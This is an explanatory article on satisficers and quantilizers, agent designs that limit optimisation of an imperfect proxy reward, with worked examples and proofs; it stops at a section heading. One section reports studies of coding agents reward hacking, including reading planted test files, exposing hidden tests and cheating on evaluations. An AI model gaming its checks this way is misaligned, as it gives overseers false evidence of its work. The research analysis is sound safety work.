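# Satisficers and Quantilizers as Designs That Trust a Proxy Reward Only Near Familiar Behaviour

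## Why a reward can be reliable for ordinary behaviour and fail under optimisation

Satisficers and quantilizers are designs for artificial agents that pursue a numerical score without maximising it. A satisficer accepts any option that scores well enough. A quantilizer picks at random among the better-scoring options within some familiar range of behaviour. Both address the problem that the score only approximates what the designers want, because they can seldom write that down exactly. The approximation tends to hold for ordinary behaviour and to fail for the rare behaviour that an intensive search finds.

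In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the score is a reward, and in decision theory it is a utility function. For a chatbot, it is often the output of a reward model, a network that predicts which answers human raters will prefer. In every case the score is a *proxy* (U) for the *true value* (V), which is what the designers want and which the agent cannot observe in full. Exam marks are a familiar proxy. They ordinarily reflect knowledge of the subject, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points out that a student under enough pressure may raise the mark by cheating, without understanding any more.

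A *maximiser* is an agent that picks the action with the highest proxy score. If the proxy score U always matched the true value V, no agent could do better. When they differ, a maximiser may pass over actions that the proxy undervalues, but it is drawn to actions that the proxy overvalues because the error raises their score. The *hidden cost* of an action therefore counts only overvaluation. It is defined as c = max(U − V, 0), the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value, or zero if it does not.

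### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in writing about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

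Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the proxy U equals the true value V plus a random error, the action with the highest score probably scored that high partly by luck. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will find them less good than their height suggested. Every imperfect proxy has this problem, but it is usually mild, because the action with the highest score still has the highest expected true value. The exception is when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. In that case, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the very highest scores can go with lower true value.

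Causal Goodhart arises when U and V are correlated only because something else affects both. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers with high scores then yields longer answers that are no better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between U and V holds across the ordinary range but changes outside it. Sometimes the designers fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line through data that curves too slightly to notice in the range they observed. Sometimes the relationship is actually different at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit, so the damage at its highest readings no longer fits the pattern seen at lower ones.

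Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect the money.

Satisficers, quantilizers and their relatives address the extremal kind, because restraint is a remedy for it but not for the others. Extremal failures occur away from the region in which people observed the proxy to work, so an agent that stays in that region mostly avoids them. If the problem is noise, an agent does better to discount its expectations and still take the top-scoring action. If the problem is a causal mistake, the agent is acting on something that does not produce the intended outcome, and acting on it less forcefully does not help. An adversary may attack the ordinary range as readily as the extremes.

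Extremal failure is also hard to predict. Demski and Garrabrant note that the proxy may show no sign of failing while optimisation is weak, and that a stronger optimiser can then enter a domain where everything behaves differently. Tests on a weak system therefore provide little evidence that the proxy will stay reliable in a stronger one.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that, in principle, an agent could maximise expected true value without restraint if it had a trustworthy probability distribution over the ways its proxy could be wrong. They worry that a powerful search selects the proposals that look best under that particular distribution, and so finds whatever its designers failed to anticipate. They would not trust a human judge under those conditions either. They also caution that a cure for one kind of Goodhart's law may not cure all four, since the kinds tend to appear at different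 levels of optimisation power, with the adversarial kind last.

The law describes a tendency, and many imperfect proxies are safe to maximise. Karwowski and colleagues tried to measure how many. They generated small simulated decision problems (grids, trees and random networks of states), drew a true reward for each, and built a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. That rate depends on how they mixed their proxies, and real designers' mistakes may not resemble random mixtures. The figure is therefore better evidence that the pattern can arise without being deliberately constructed than of how often it will arise in practice.

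### The premise that the designs share

The *trusted distribution* (D) defines the ordinary behaviour that an agent is meant to stay near. It is a probability distribution over actions, such as the things people usually do in a given situation, or the answers a language model gives before training on the reward. It is also called the base distribution or the reference policy.

The premise is that the proxy is well behaved on D, meaning that actions drawn at random from D have a small average hidden cost, k. Designers who supply D and a bound on k indicate where the low-error actions lie without estimating V or the error of any single action. A later theorem extends the idea from single choices to sequences of decisions. Satisficers rely on the premise least explicitly, since their threshold does not involve D, and how much they still need it is disputed.

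The premise limits only the average hidden cost under D, so individual errors can still be large. Hidden cost is never negative, so an action that D produces with probability p can hide a cost of at most k/p. That limit is 2k for an action that people take half the time, and a million times k for one that they take once in a million occasions. There is no limit for an action that D never produces. The premise therefore gives less reason to trust the proxy for rarer actions, which a maximiser is liable to choose.

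### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a small numerical example. A language model can give three outputs, here labelled A, B and C, in reply to a prompt. D is the model's behaviour before training on the reward. V is the probability that the output is acceptable. U gives 60% of its weight to V and 40% to a spurious feature that raters reward. Output C is rare and scores far higher than the others on the spurious feature.

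| Output | Probability under D | True value (V) | Proxy score (U) | Hidden cost (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

An agent that samples from D gets an average true value of 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. A maximiser chooses C every time and gets 0.4, which is worse than the agent that ignores the proxy and samples from D. Compared with choosing A, the maximiser gains 0.02 in proxy score but loses 0.5 in true value.

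The proxy would have looked fine beforehand. Gans notes that U and V are positively correlated under D, and the correlation works out at about 0.88, which most people would consider excellent. C is too rare to lower the correlation much. An engineer who checked a hundred outputs drawn from D would have a 13% chance of never seeing C.

The average hidden cost under D is k = 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048. The maximiser incurs 0.24, fifty times as much, because it produces C fifty times as often as D does. This multiple is the *density ratio*, the probability of an action under the agent's policy divided by its probability under D. Someone who knew D and k but not V could use the k/p limit to infer that the proxy overstates A by no more than about 0.01 but could overstate C by as much as 0.24.

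Sampling from D also falls short of the 0.9 that A would yield. The proxy U could be used to do better, since it correctly ranks A above B. The design problem is to use that ranking without also using U's ranking of C above A.

The example also depends on D being trustworthy. C is only a poor answer here. If its true value were −100, sampling from D would itself give an average true value of about −1.3, and staying close to D would not protect against harm. The premise helps with harms that familiar behaviour almost never causes, but not with those it causes regularly.

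### Current agents and flawed rewards

Language-model agents now carry out long software tasks, which are usually scored by automatic tests. Passing the tests is the proxy, and a correct solution reached by legitimate means is the true value. The two diverge mostly on hard tasks. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, in an environment with no leaked answers to find. Nearly every model tried at some point to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Such attempts were rare on easy problems, so a developer who watched only routine work would have seen few of them.

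The gap can be large enough to make a measurement useless. The independent evaluator METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and METR regards neither number as robust. In some cases, the model packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial Goodhart aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxy, but that is no longer true of models like GPT-5.6 Sol.

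Telling an agent not to cheat helps, though unevenly. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted the reference solution and the tests in a folder that five leading agents could open, across 89 tasks, and logged every access. With the ordinary prompt, the agents opened the planted files in 22.7% to 47.7% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts roughly halved the rate for four agents but raised it for the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 47.7% to 59.8%. When the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it, three agents stopped entirely, but Gemini still opened the files in 16.3% of runs.

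The figures for the ordinary prompt need careful interpretation, because that prompt did not forbid using the folder, and in at least one run the agent told the user what it had read. The difference between the results for the two instructions is more informative. A specific ban works well, but designers can ban only the exploits they know about. This is a large part of the appeal of designs that need no list of exploits.

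Telling agents what earns acceptance makes them more likely to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents were given programming problems in which one test was faulty and were told not to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. A further experiment traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

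Further training on the flawed reward can make the problem worse. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted small grid puzzles with two scores, a reward the agent observes and a hidden one that reflects what the designers intended. In one puzzle, the models took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward but 13.39 on the hidden one. Confusion may explain part of the shortfall in these puzzles, since the prompts did not state the goal. In a different puzzle, telling one model the goal raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the maximum of about 45. But training smaller models directly on the observed reward widened the gap between the two scores.

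The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model covered attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tasks at least some of the time, with no clear trend in cheating as capability rose. The institute attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

None of these agents is strictly a maximiser. Gui thinks the behaviour is a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer was available. If so, the agents are repeating a habit rather than searching afresh for the highest score. Still, training towards a score was enough to produce behaviour that the score overvalues.

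People who accept this diagnosis disagree about what to do. Some would have the agent stop at a threshold, so that it has no reason to prefer C once A is good enough. Others would have it sample from trusted behaviour, favouring high scores, so that C stays rare. Still others would let the agent optimise but penalise it for distance from D or for uncertainty about the score. Sceptics doubt that any of these is enough, because they suspect that an agent restrained enough to avoid C would be too weak to be worth building.

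## The case for stopping at a good enough score: satisficers

The idea of stopping at a good enough option comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described a person who looks through the options until one is acceptable, then takes it. He called this *satisficing* in 1956. Traditional theory instead assumed an "economic man" who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings and can calculate which course of action ranks highest on his scale of preferences. Simon doubted that real people and firms choose this way.

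*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of research on the idea. They describe Simon's model as a search for an option that meets an aspiration level, which is the lowest value the chooser will accept. Someone looking for a house might have separate aspiration levels for price, size and location, and might lower one after seeing several houses that fail it. Someone who knows every option, outcome and probability, and can do the calculation, usually does better by maximising. Satisficing can do better when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or when there are too many options to compare, as in chess.

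AI safety researchers borrowed the stopping rule for a different reason. Simon's chooser stops because finding the best option is too hard, whereas an AI system may easily find the top-scoring action, and the danger is in taking it. An agent that accepts any action above a threshold has no reason to search among extreme scores, and if ordinary actions reach the threshold, it can stop at one of them. Designers need to set a threshold, but they don't need a trusted distribution D or an estimate of the proxy's error.

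### Capping the score, or accepting less than the maximum

The simplest way to build such an agent is to cap its utility, so that outcomes beyond a certain point earn nothing more, and then let it maximise as before. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why this fails in *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. His example is an AI asked to paint one car pink, which is meant to stop after one car and not fill the galaxy with pink cars. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that extra pink cars are worth nothing in themselves.

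However, the agent can never be completely certain that a car is pink, and its expected utility equals the probability that one is. It therefore prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with 0.999. Spare cars, better sensors and defences against interference all raise the probability slightly. As long as using more energy always adds a little certainty, the agent does best by using all the energy it can reach, even though its utility is capped.

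A threshold on *expected* utility removes this pressure. If the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can paint one car and stop, and it gains nothing from greater certainty. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives a similar example with paperclips. An agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9 can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximiser with a capped utility might go on counting them obsessively.

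The threshold has its own problem, which a reader raised in the comments on Armstrong's post. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so it passes a threshold of 9 even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent with utility capped at 9 would reject the gamble because it would value the prize at only 9. Designers can avoid both problems by applying the threshold to the expected value of a capped utility, as in the 0.95 rule for the pink car.

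### The threshold does not choose the action

Even the improved rule only divides actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A plan that makes a pink car 99.999999% certain by extreme means also meets the 0.95 threshold. The agent still needs a rule for choosing among the acceptable actions, and most of its safety depends on that rule. Simon's chooser took the first acceptable option it found. An agent could also pick at random, or pick the acceptable action that uses the fewest resources or the least time, though in the last two cases it becomes a maximiser again, of thrift or speed. Armstrong came to see this gap as a separate problem. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists his March 2015 post "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", followed within a week by two more on how to limit a satisficer.

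The three outputs from the earlier example show how much the rule matters. Output A had a proxy score of 0.62 and a true value of 0.9, B had 0.48 and 0.6, and the rare output C had 0.64 and 0.4.

| Threshold on proxy score | Outputs that pass | True value the agent may obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | A, B, C | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 0.60 | A, C | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 0.63 | C | 0.4 |
| 0.65 | none | depends on what the agent does next |

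At a threshold of 0.60, an arbitrary choice yields a true value anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Tossing a coin between A and C gives 0.65 on average, which is worse than the 0.743 from sampling D and ignoring the proxy. An agent that sampled from D until an output passed would nearly always end up with A, and this procedure is close to the idea behind quantilizers. At a threshold of 0.63, only the bad output passes, so the satisficer makes the same choice as a maximiser.

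The figure of 0.63 is the midpoint between the two highest scores. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) use such a midpoint as the "optimal" threshold for an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. They point out that satisficing with this threshold is equivalent to optimising, because only the best option passes. That is an advantage in their setting, where the payoff is the real goal. With a flawed proxy, the same threshold leaves only the top-scoring action, which may be the worst available, as C is.

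They also studied thresholds that no option can meet. Their agent then kept exploring without settling, and it did better when it adjusted the threshold based on its results. An agent with a flawed proxy should probably not keep exploring in this situation, because prolonged search can lead it to actions the proxy overvalues. It could instead refuse to act. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, built a small language model that chooses among actions proposed for a software agent and rejects them all if each falls below a minimum on at least one goal. It refused in all 80 test cases where every proposal was destructive, but also in 28.75% of the cases that contained a safe option.

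A simpler model with an added "refuse" option did as well on the destructive cases and chose the safe option more often, in 87.5% of cases compared with 71.25%. The explicit minimums helped when an operator changed the priorities or the minimums, because the simpler model could not account for such changes.

Designers therefore have to set the threshold low enough for good actions to reach it, and they still need a way to exclude bad actions that score above it. To set it well, they need to know what scores good, ordinary behaviour tends to earn. That is much of the information in D, so the satisficer is less independent of a trusted distribution than it appears.

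### Whether satisficers become maximisers

A satisficer that can modify itself has one more acceptable plan, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong argues in a 2011 post that the expected value of U is at least as high if an agent maximises U as if the same agent only satisfices, because whenever the two would choose differently, the maximiser takes the action with the higher expected U. (He makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) So if a satisficer has some strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by becoming a maximiser. This is easier if the strategy is complicated and the self-modification is simple. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers have very carefully ruled out this kind of self-modification.

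The comparison shows that a satisficer could acceptably turn itself into a maximiser. Doing so meets the threshold, but so does carrying out the original strategy, and a satisficer does not rank acceptable plans by how far they exceed the threshold. To argue that a satisficer would tend to become a maximiser, Armstrong supposes that it takes the easiest acceptable plan. The argument also assumes that becoming a maximiser is easier than carrying out the original strategy. For a task as simple as painting a car, that seems unlikely, since the agent would have to rewrite its own decision procedure.

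One of the readers, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer must become a maximiser to meet its threshold. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines, she gets 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, so her expectation is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

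The case is valid but narrow. Nine is the highest expected value that any strategy in the game can give, so Sally's threshold is at the maximum, much as 0.63 leaves only output C in the earlier example. With a threshold of 8.5, she would not need to change. Other readers noted that a satisficer that chooses a complete strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself even at 9, because it would plan to decline the first offer. Such an agent behaves like a maximiser when only a maximising strategy meets the threshold, but it can still apply its own selection rule when several strategies do.

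A satisficer that cannot modify itself could still build a maximiser as a separate system, or hand the task to one that keeps gathering resources after the satisficer has finished. Yudkowsky adds that an agent can also move towards maximising in much smaller steps, since at many points in its reasoning, taking the highest-ranking solution is as easy as taking a random good one. In his terms, satisficing is reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable, because a satisficer can equally approve of building a maximiser.

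Some obvious repairs fail. One is to require that the expected score never fall below the threshold. Armstrong answered that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, since its expectation could not drop without new information. Another reader suggested requiring adequate amounts of several things, so that an extreme plan for one would fail on the others. Armstrong replied that the agent could treat the smallest surplus over any threshold as a single score and require its expected value to be positive. This test is stricter than separate thresholds, because a coin toss between plenty of one thing and plenty of another can meet both thresholds on average while always leaving one thing short. But if any plan can pass the stricter test, an agent that maximised the smallest surplus would pass it too, so the test still permits maximising. The reader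 answered that the more things the thresholds cover, the harder it becomes to neglect whatever they leave out.

The argument shows a tendency to maximise only if the threshold is close to the maximum or the selection rule favours maximising plans, for example because they are easier. Calling satisficers "as dangerous as maximisers" is therefore too strong. But permitting maximising plans is still a serious defect in a safety measure, because the threshold does not exclude the plans that designers most want to exclude.

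### Aiming for a target range

Another suggestion in the comments was to give the agent an upper limit as well, so that it values only an expected output of between 8 and 11 paperclips. Handing the work to a paperclip maximiser would then overshoot and fail. Armstrong considered this just another bounded utility function to maximise. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators have developed the same intuition without maximising anything. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) presents the work of their project, SatisfIA, on agents whose goals are targets they should neither miss nor exceed.

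Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, start with a single quantity, such as the number of apples in a household, and do not assume that more is better. The agent's goal is to make the expected total equal a target. It first uses a model of its environment to work out, for every situation and every action, the lowest and highest expected totals that remain achievable. It then repeats the following steps:

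1. For each action, it takes the current target, or the nearest value that the action can still achieve.
2. It picks one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. After seeing the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals that are now achievable.

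In an example from Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, walk to a market that sells three or six apples, or take a bus that reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, which gives between 2 and 4 apples on average. The agent could walk with probability 5/6, aim for three apples, and otherwise stay at home, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If it takes the bus instead, its target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so on reaching the market it sets a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the method always meets an achievable target in expectation, provided that the model of the environment is correct.

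Meeting a target on average does not by itself make behaviour moderate, because an agent could do so by deciding at random, once, whether to maximise or minimise throughout. An agent that had to restore the pre-industrial global temperature might then cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. Many different policies can meet the same target, however, so designers can use other criteria to choose among them.

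*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each. At each step the agent can pick any available action, which it then balances with others that pull the expected totals back towards the target. Safety criteria guide these picks. One criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. Another is the *KL divergence* from a default policy, perhaps learned from watching people. It is the average, under the agent's policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio, and it grows as the agent favours actions that are rare under the default.

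They advise making safer actions more probable while keeping some randomness, rather than minimising any of these criteria outright, because a safety measure is also a proxy. They suggest that a random adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, which is true only if harmful actions are a small share of the adequate ones.

Suppose an agent choosing among the three outputs must make the expected proxy score exactly 0.6. A and C both score above that, so it has to mix in some B. It could choose A with probability 6/7 and B otherwise, for an average true value of about 0.86, or C with probability 3/4 and B otherwise, for an average of 0.45. Both mixtures meet the target, but the KL divergence from D is about 0.3 for the mixture with A and 2.55 for the mixture with C. A secondary criterion that favours low divergence from D therefore protects against the flawed proxy in this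 case by selecting the mixture with A.

An upper limit deals with the version of Armstrong's argument in which the agent becomes a maximiser of its own score, because a maximiser would overshoot the limit. But the proof covers only the expected total, so it does not rule out plans that reach the right total by building some other powerful system, unless a safety criterion happens to penalise them.

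### Learning to hit a target

These planning methods need an explicit model of the environment. In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, Dumas (2023), then an intern under Heitzig, tried to get similar behaviour from agents that learn by trial and error. He modified Q-learning, which learns to estimate the total future reward that follows each action, and its neural-network version, DQN. The tests used three simple environments: repeated choices among options with noisy payoffs, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty room with an exit. He scaled the rewards so that the best policy earned 1, and generally averaged results over 10 training runs with 100 evaluations each.

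Dumas's first agents aimed, at every step, for a fixed fraction of the way from the worst available action to the best. The agents learned this easily but were hard to control. Their total reward rose in proportion to the fraction in the repeated-choice task but roughly with its square in the boat race, so designers could not tell in advance what total they would get. Dumas also worried that an agent set slightly below the maximum might still be close enough to maximising to exploit flaws in the reward.

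He then gave the agent a target for the whole episode and compared two ways of updating it. The simpler one subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. This can fail, because an agent that wants 10 and receives 15 on its first step would need −5 from the rest, which may be impossible. The other, the rescaling step from the planning algorithm, avoids this problem in theory, but subtraction was more stable in practice. Rescaling depends on accurate estimates of how much reward each action leads to, and those were poor early in training, whereas a maximiser only has to rank its actions correctly.

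*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023), a later account of the project, reports that in the repeated-choice task the agent underestimated what was achievable, so it began each episode with maximising actions and overshot its target. Later in training, it learned to avoid reward towards the end of the episode, which brought the average back down. An agent that meets its target this way still spends part of every episode maximising the proxy, which the design is meant to prevent.

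Training the upper and lower estimates separately helped. After a million steps, rescaling matched subtraction in the boat race and the repeated-choice task, but performance in the empty room remained poor. Dumas concluded that the results were promising for the repeated-choice task but that the method was not yet stable enough to replace ordinary maximising. The experiments measured how closely agents hit a target reward and included no separate true value, so they did not directly test whether aiming for a target protects against a flawed proxy. Dima and colleagues have since reported preliminary signs that learning can work with a single quantity.

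### Thresholds on some rewards and maximisation of another

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also applies a partial form of satisficing to language models. Its method, *SITAlign*, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold on average. It works as the model writes, without further training. At each step it takes ten candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) and estimates the rewards each would lead to. Among the probabilities for these candidates that meet the thresholds, it then looks for those with the highest expected main reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model.

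The solution multiplies each token's original probability by exp[(Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + …)/β], where Q₁ is the estimated main reward, Q₂ and so on are the other rewards, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each λ is a weight that is zero when its reward exceeds the threshold, so a reward with a threshold affects the text only when it is at risk of falling short. SITAlign approximates the weights because computing them exactly would be too slow.

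The case for thresholds is based on a small experiment. The researchers generated 20 responses to each test prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with a harmlessness reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge whether they were harmless. More than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher passed, which suggested that raising the score much further would bring little benefit.

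With the threshold at −12, SITAlign beat a leading method that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. GPT-4 compared both methods' answers with a baseline model's, and SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was higher by 22.3%. On a second task, which combined helpfulness with a threshold on humour, the gain was about 10%. As expected, the competing method scored higher on the rewards that SITAlign only had to keep above a threshold. Raising the harmlessness threshold increased harmlessness slightly and reduced helpfulness.

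These results support using thresholds for goals that barely improve with more optimisation. They provide little evidence about whether satisficing can reduce over-optimisation of a flawed reward, the problem it was supposed to solve, because SITAlign still maximises its main reward. If the helpfulness model overvalues some rare kind of answer, the method will favour that kind of answer, and only the KL penalty will limit this.

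## The case for sampling from the best part of trusted behaviour: quantilizers

A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which of the acceptable actions the agent will take. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed that the agent draw its action at random from the better-scoring part of ordinary behaviour. Taylor called this agent a quantilizer because it draws from the top quantile, or fraction, of a distribution.

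MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper*, describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing. MIRI expects both kinds of agent to come up with fewer extraordinary strategies, which would reduce the benefits of very capable AI as well as the risks. Quantilizing adds a trusted distribution D, which determines how the agent chooses among good actions. It also lets designers calculate how much more hidden harm the agent could cause than one that samples directly from D.

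MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. It could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness, and a carelessly written proxy might score that plan highly. If D gives the plan almost no probability, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however well it scores.

### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply the proxy U, the trusted distribution D and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then does the following:

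1. It works out the expected proxy score of every action that D can produce.
2. It ranks these actions from the highest score to the lowest.
3. It goes down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under D, until the total reaches q. The action at which this happens is the cut-off.
4. It gives each action above the cut-off its probability under D, divided by q.
5. It gives the cut-off action whatever probability is left, and gives lower-ranked actions none.
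6. It draws one action at random from the resulting distribution.

In the earlier example with three outputs, the overvalued output C has the highest proxy reward, followed by A and then B. With q = 0.25, C's probability of 0.02 under D is below q, and adding A's 0.49 brings the sum above q, so A is the cut-off. The quantilizer gives C a probability of 0.02/0.25 = 0.08, A the remaining 0.92, and B zero.

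Several actions may tie at the cut-off. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows the agent to rank tied actions in any order, so one of them may get all the remaining probability. Under the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tied actions share that probability in proportion to their probabilities under D. Suppose A were two answers with the same score, with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.10 under D. An agent that ranked the more common answer first would give it all 0.92. Under the proportional rule, the two would get about 0.73 and 0.19. Taylor's guarantee holds either way, but the proportional rule keeps the agent closer to D.

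At q = 1, the agent draws from D and ignores the proxy, which makes it an imitator. As q approaches 0, it settles on the highest-scoring action that D can produce. In the example, it picks C every time once q is 0.02 or less. An unrestricted maximiser might instead choose an action that D never produces, which a quantilizer gives no probability at any q.

### The guarantee

The safety argument depends on no action becoming more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. Actions above the cut-off become exactly 1/q times as likely, and those below it get probability zero. Only the cut-off action needs a proof, which Carey supplies. The cut-off action and those above it have a total probability of at least q under D, so if each were given probability D(a)/q, the total would be at least 1. The actions above the cut-off do get D(a)/q, and the cut-off action gets only the remaining probability,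 which is therefore at most D(a)/q.

The limit on hidden cost follows directly. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, its expected hidden cost is

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = k/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top 10% of D, has at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of D, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

The argument also works for the probability of a particular disaster, if c is 1 for actions that cause it and 0 for all others. If people acting normally would cause the disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would cause it at most once in ten thousand decisions. The guarantee is only relative to D, so whether this rate is safe enough depends on the disaster.

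The inequality requires a cost that is never negative. Hidden cost as defined here meets this condition. However, designers who know only the proxy's net error, in which undervalued actions offset overvalued ones, need a further assumption, discussed in a later section. MIRI also cautions that much depends on how designers specify D, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly over a series of decisions.

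The same property gives a partial answer to Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Building a maximiser is an effective way to reach a threshold, but MIRI notes that maximising is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If an action drawn from D has probability p of handing the task to a maximiser, the quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q, even if that plan has the highest score. The protection is weaker the larger p is. People now delegate a great deal of work to AI agents, so a D based on current behaviour would include some delegation, and designers would have to decide how much of it they trust.

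### Why no other policy scores higher under the same limit

Other policies, such as sampling from D, also keep their expected cost within 1/q times that of D. Taylor proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of all policies that stay within this limit for every cost function.

The first half of the proof shows that a policy P that respects the limit for every cost function must keep P(a) at or below D(a)/q for every action a. Suppose instead that P makes some action a* more than 1/q times as likely as D does, and take a hidden cost of 1/D(a*) at a* and zero everywhere else. The average cost is 1 under D and P(a*)/D(a*) under P, which is more than 1/q, so P breaks the limit. If D never produces a* but P sometimes does, a cost at a* adds nothing to the average under D and can make the average under P arbitrarily large, so P breaks the limit here too.

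The second half of the argument finds the best policy under these caps. The agent distributes a total probability of 1 and can give each action a at most D(a)/q. If a lower-scoring action has some probability while a higher-scoring one is below its cap, moving probability to the higher-scoring action raises the expected score. No such improvement is left only when the agent has filled actions to their caps in order, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probability runs out. That policy is the quantilizer.

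This also explains why the agent draws at random instead of always taking one good action. A policy that always takes action a has a density ratio of 1/D(a). For output A, that is only about 2. But a language model gives any particular page of text a tiny probability, so always returning the same page would have an enormous density ratio, and the guarantee would be worthless. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, any fixed choice leaves the possible loss unlimited. This is true even if the algorithm picks the action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to D.

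The theorem is for designers who know only the hidden cost's average under D. If they knew that C was the overvalued output, they would drop it and choose A every time, for a true value of 0.9. Extreme scores are the most suspicious, but designers who know only the average gain nothing by always discarding the top of the ranking, because a policy that does so has the same worst case as a quantilizer with the same largest density ratio, and its proxy score is no higher. One answer to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2023, is that discarding the top can be the best policy if designers assume that the proxy gets worse more quickly than Taylor's premise implies.

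### Choosing q to guarantee the most true value

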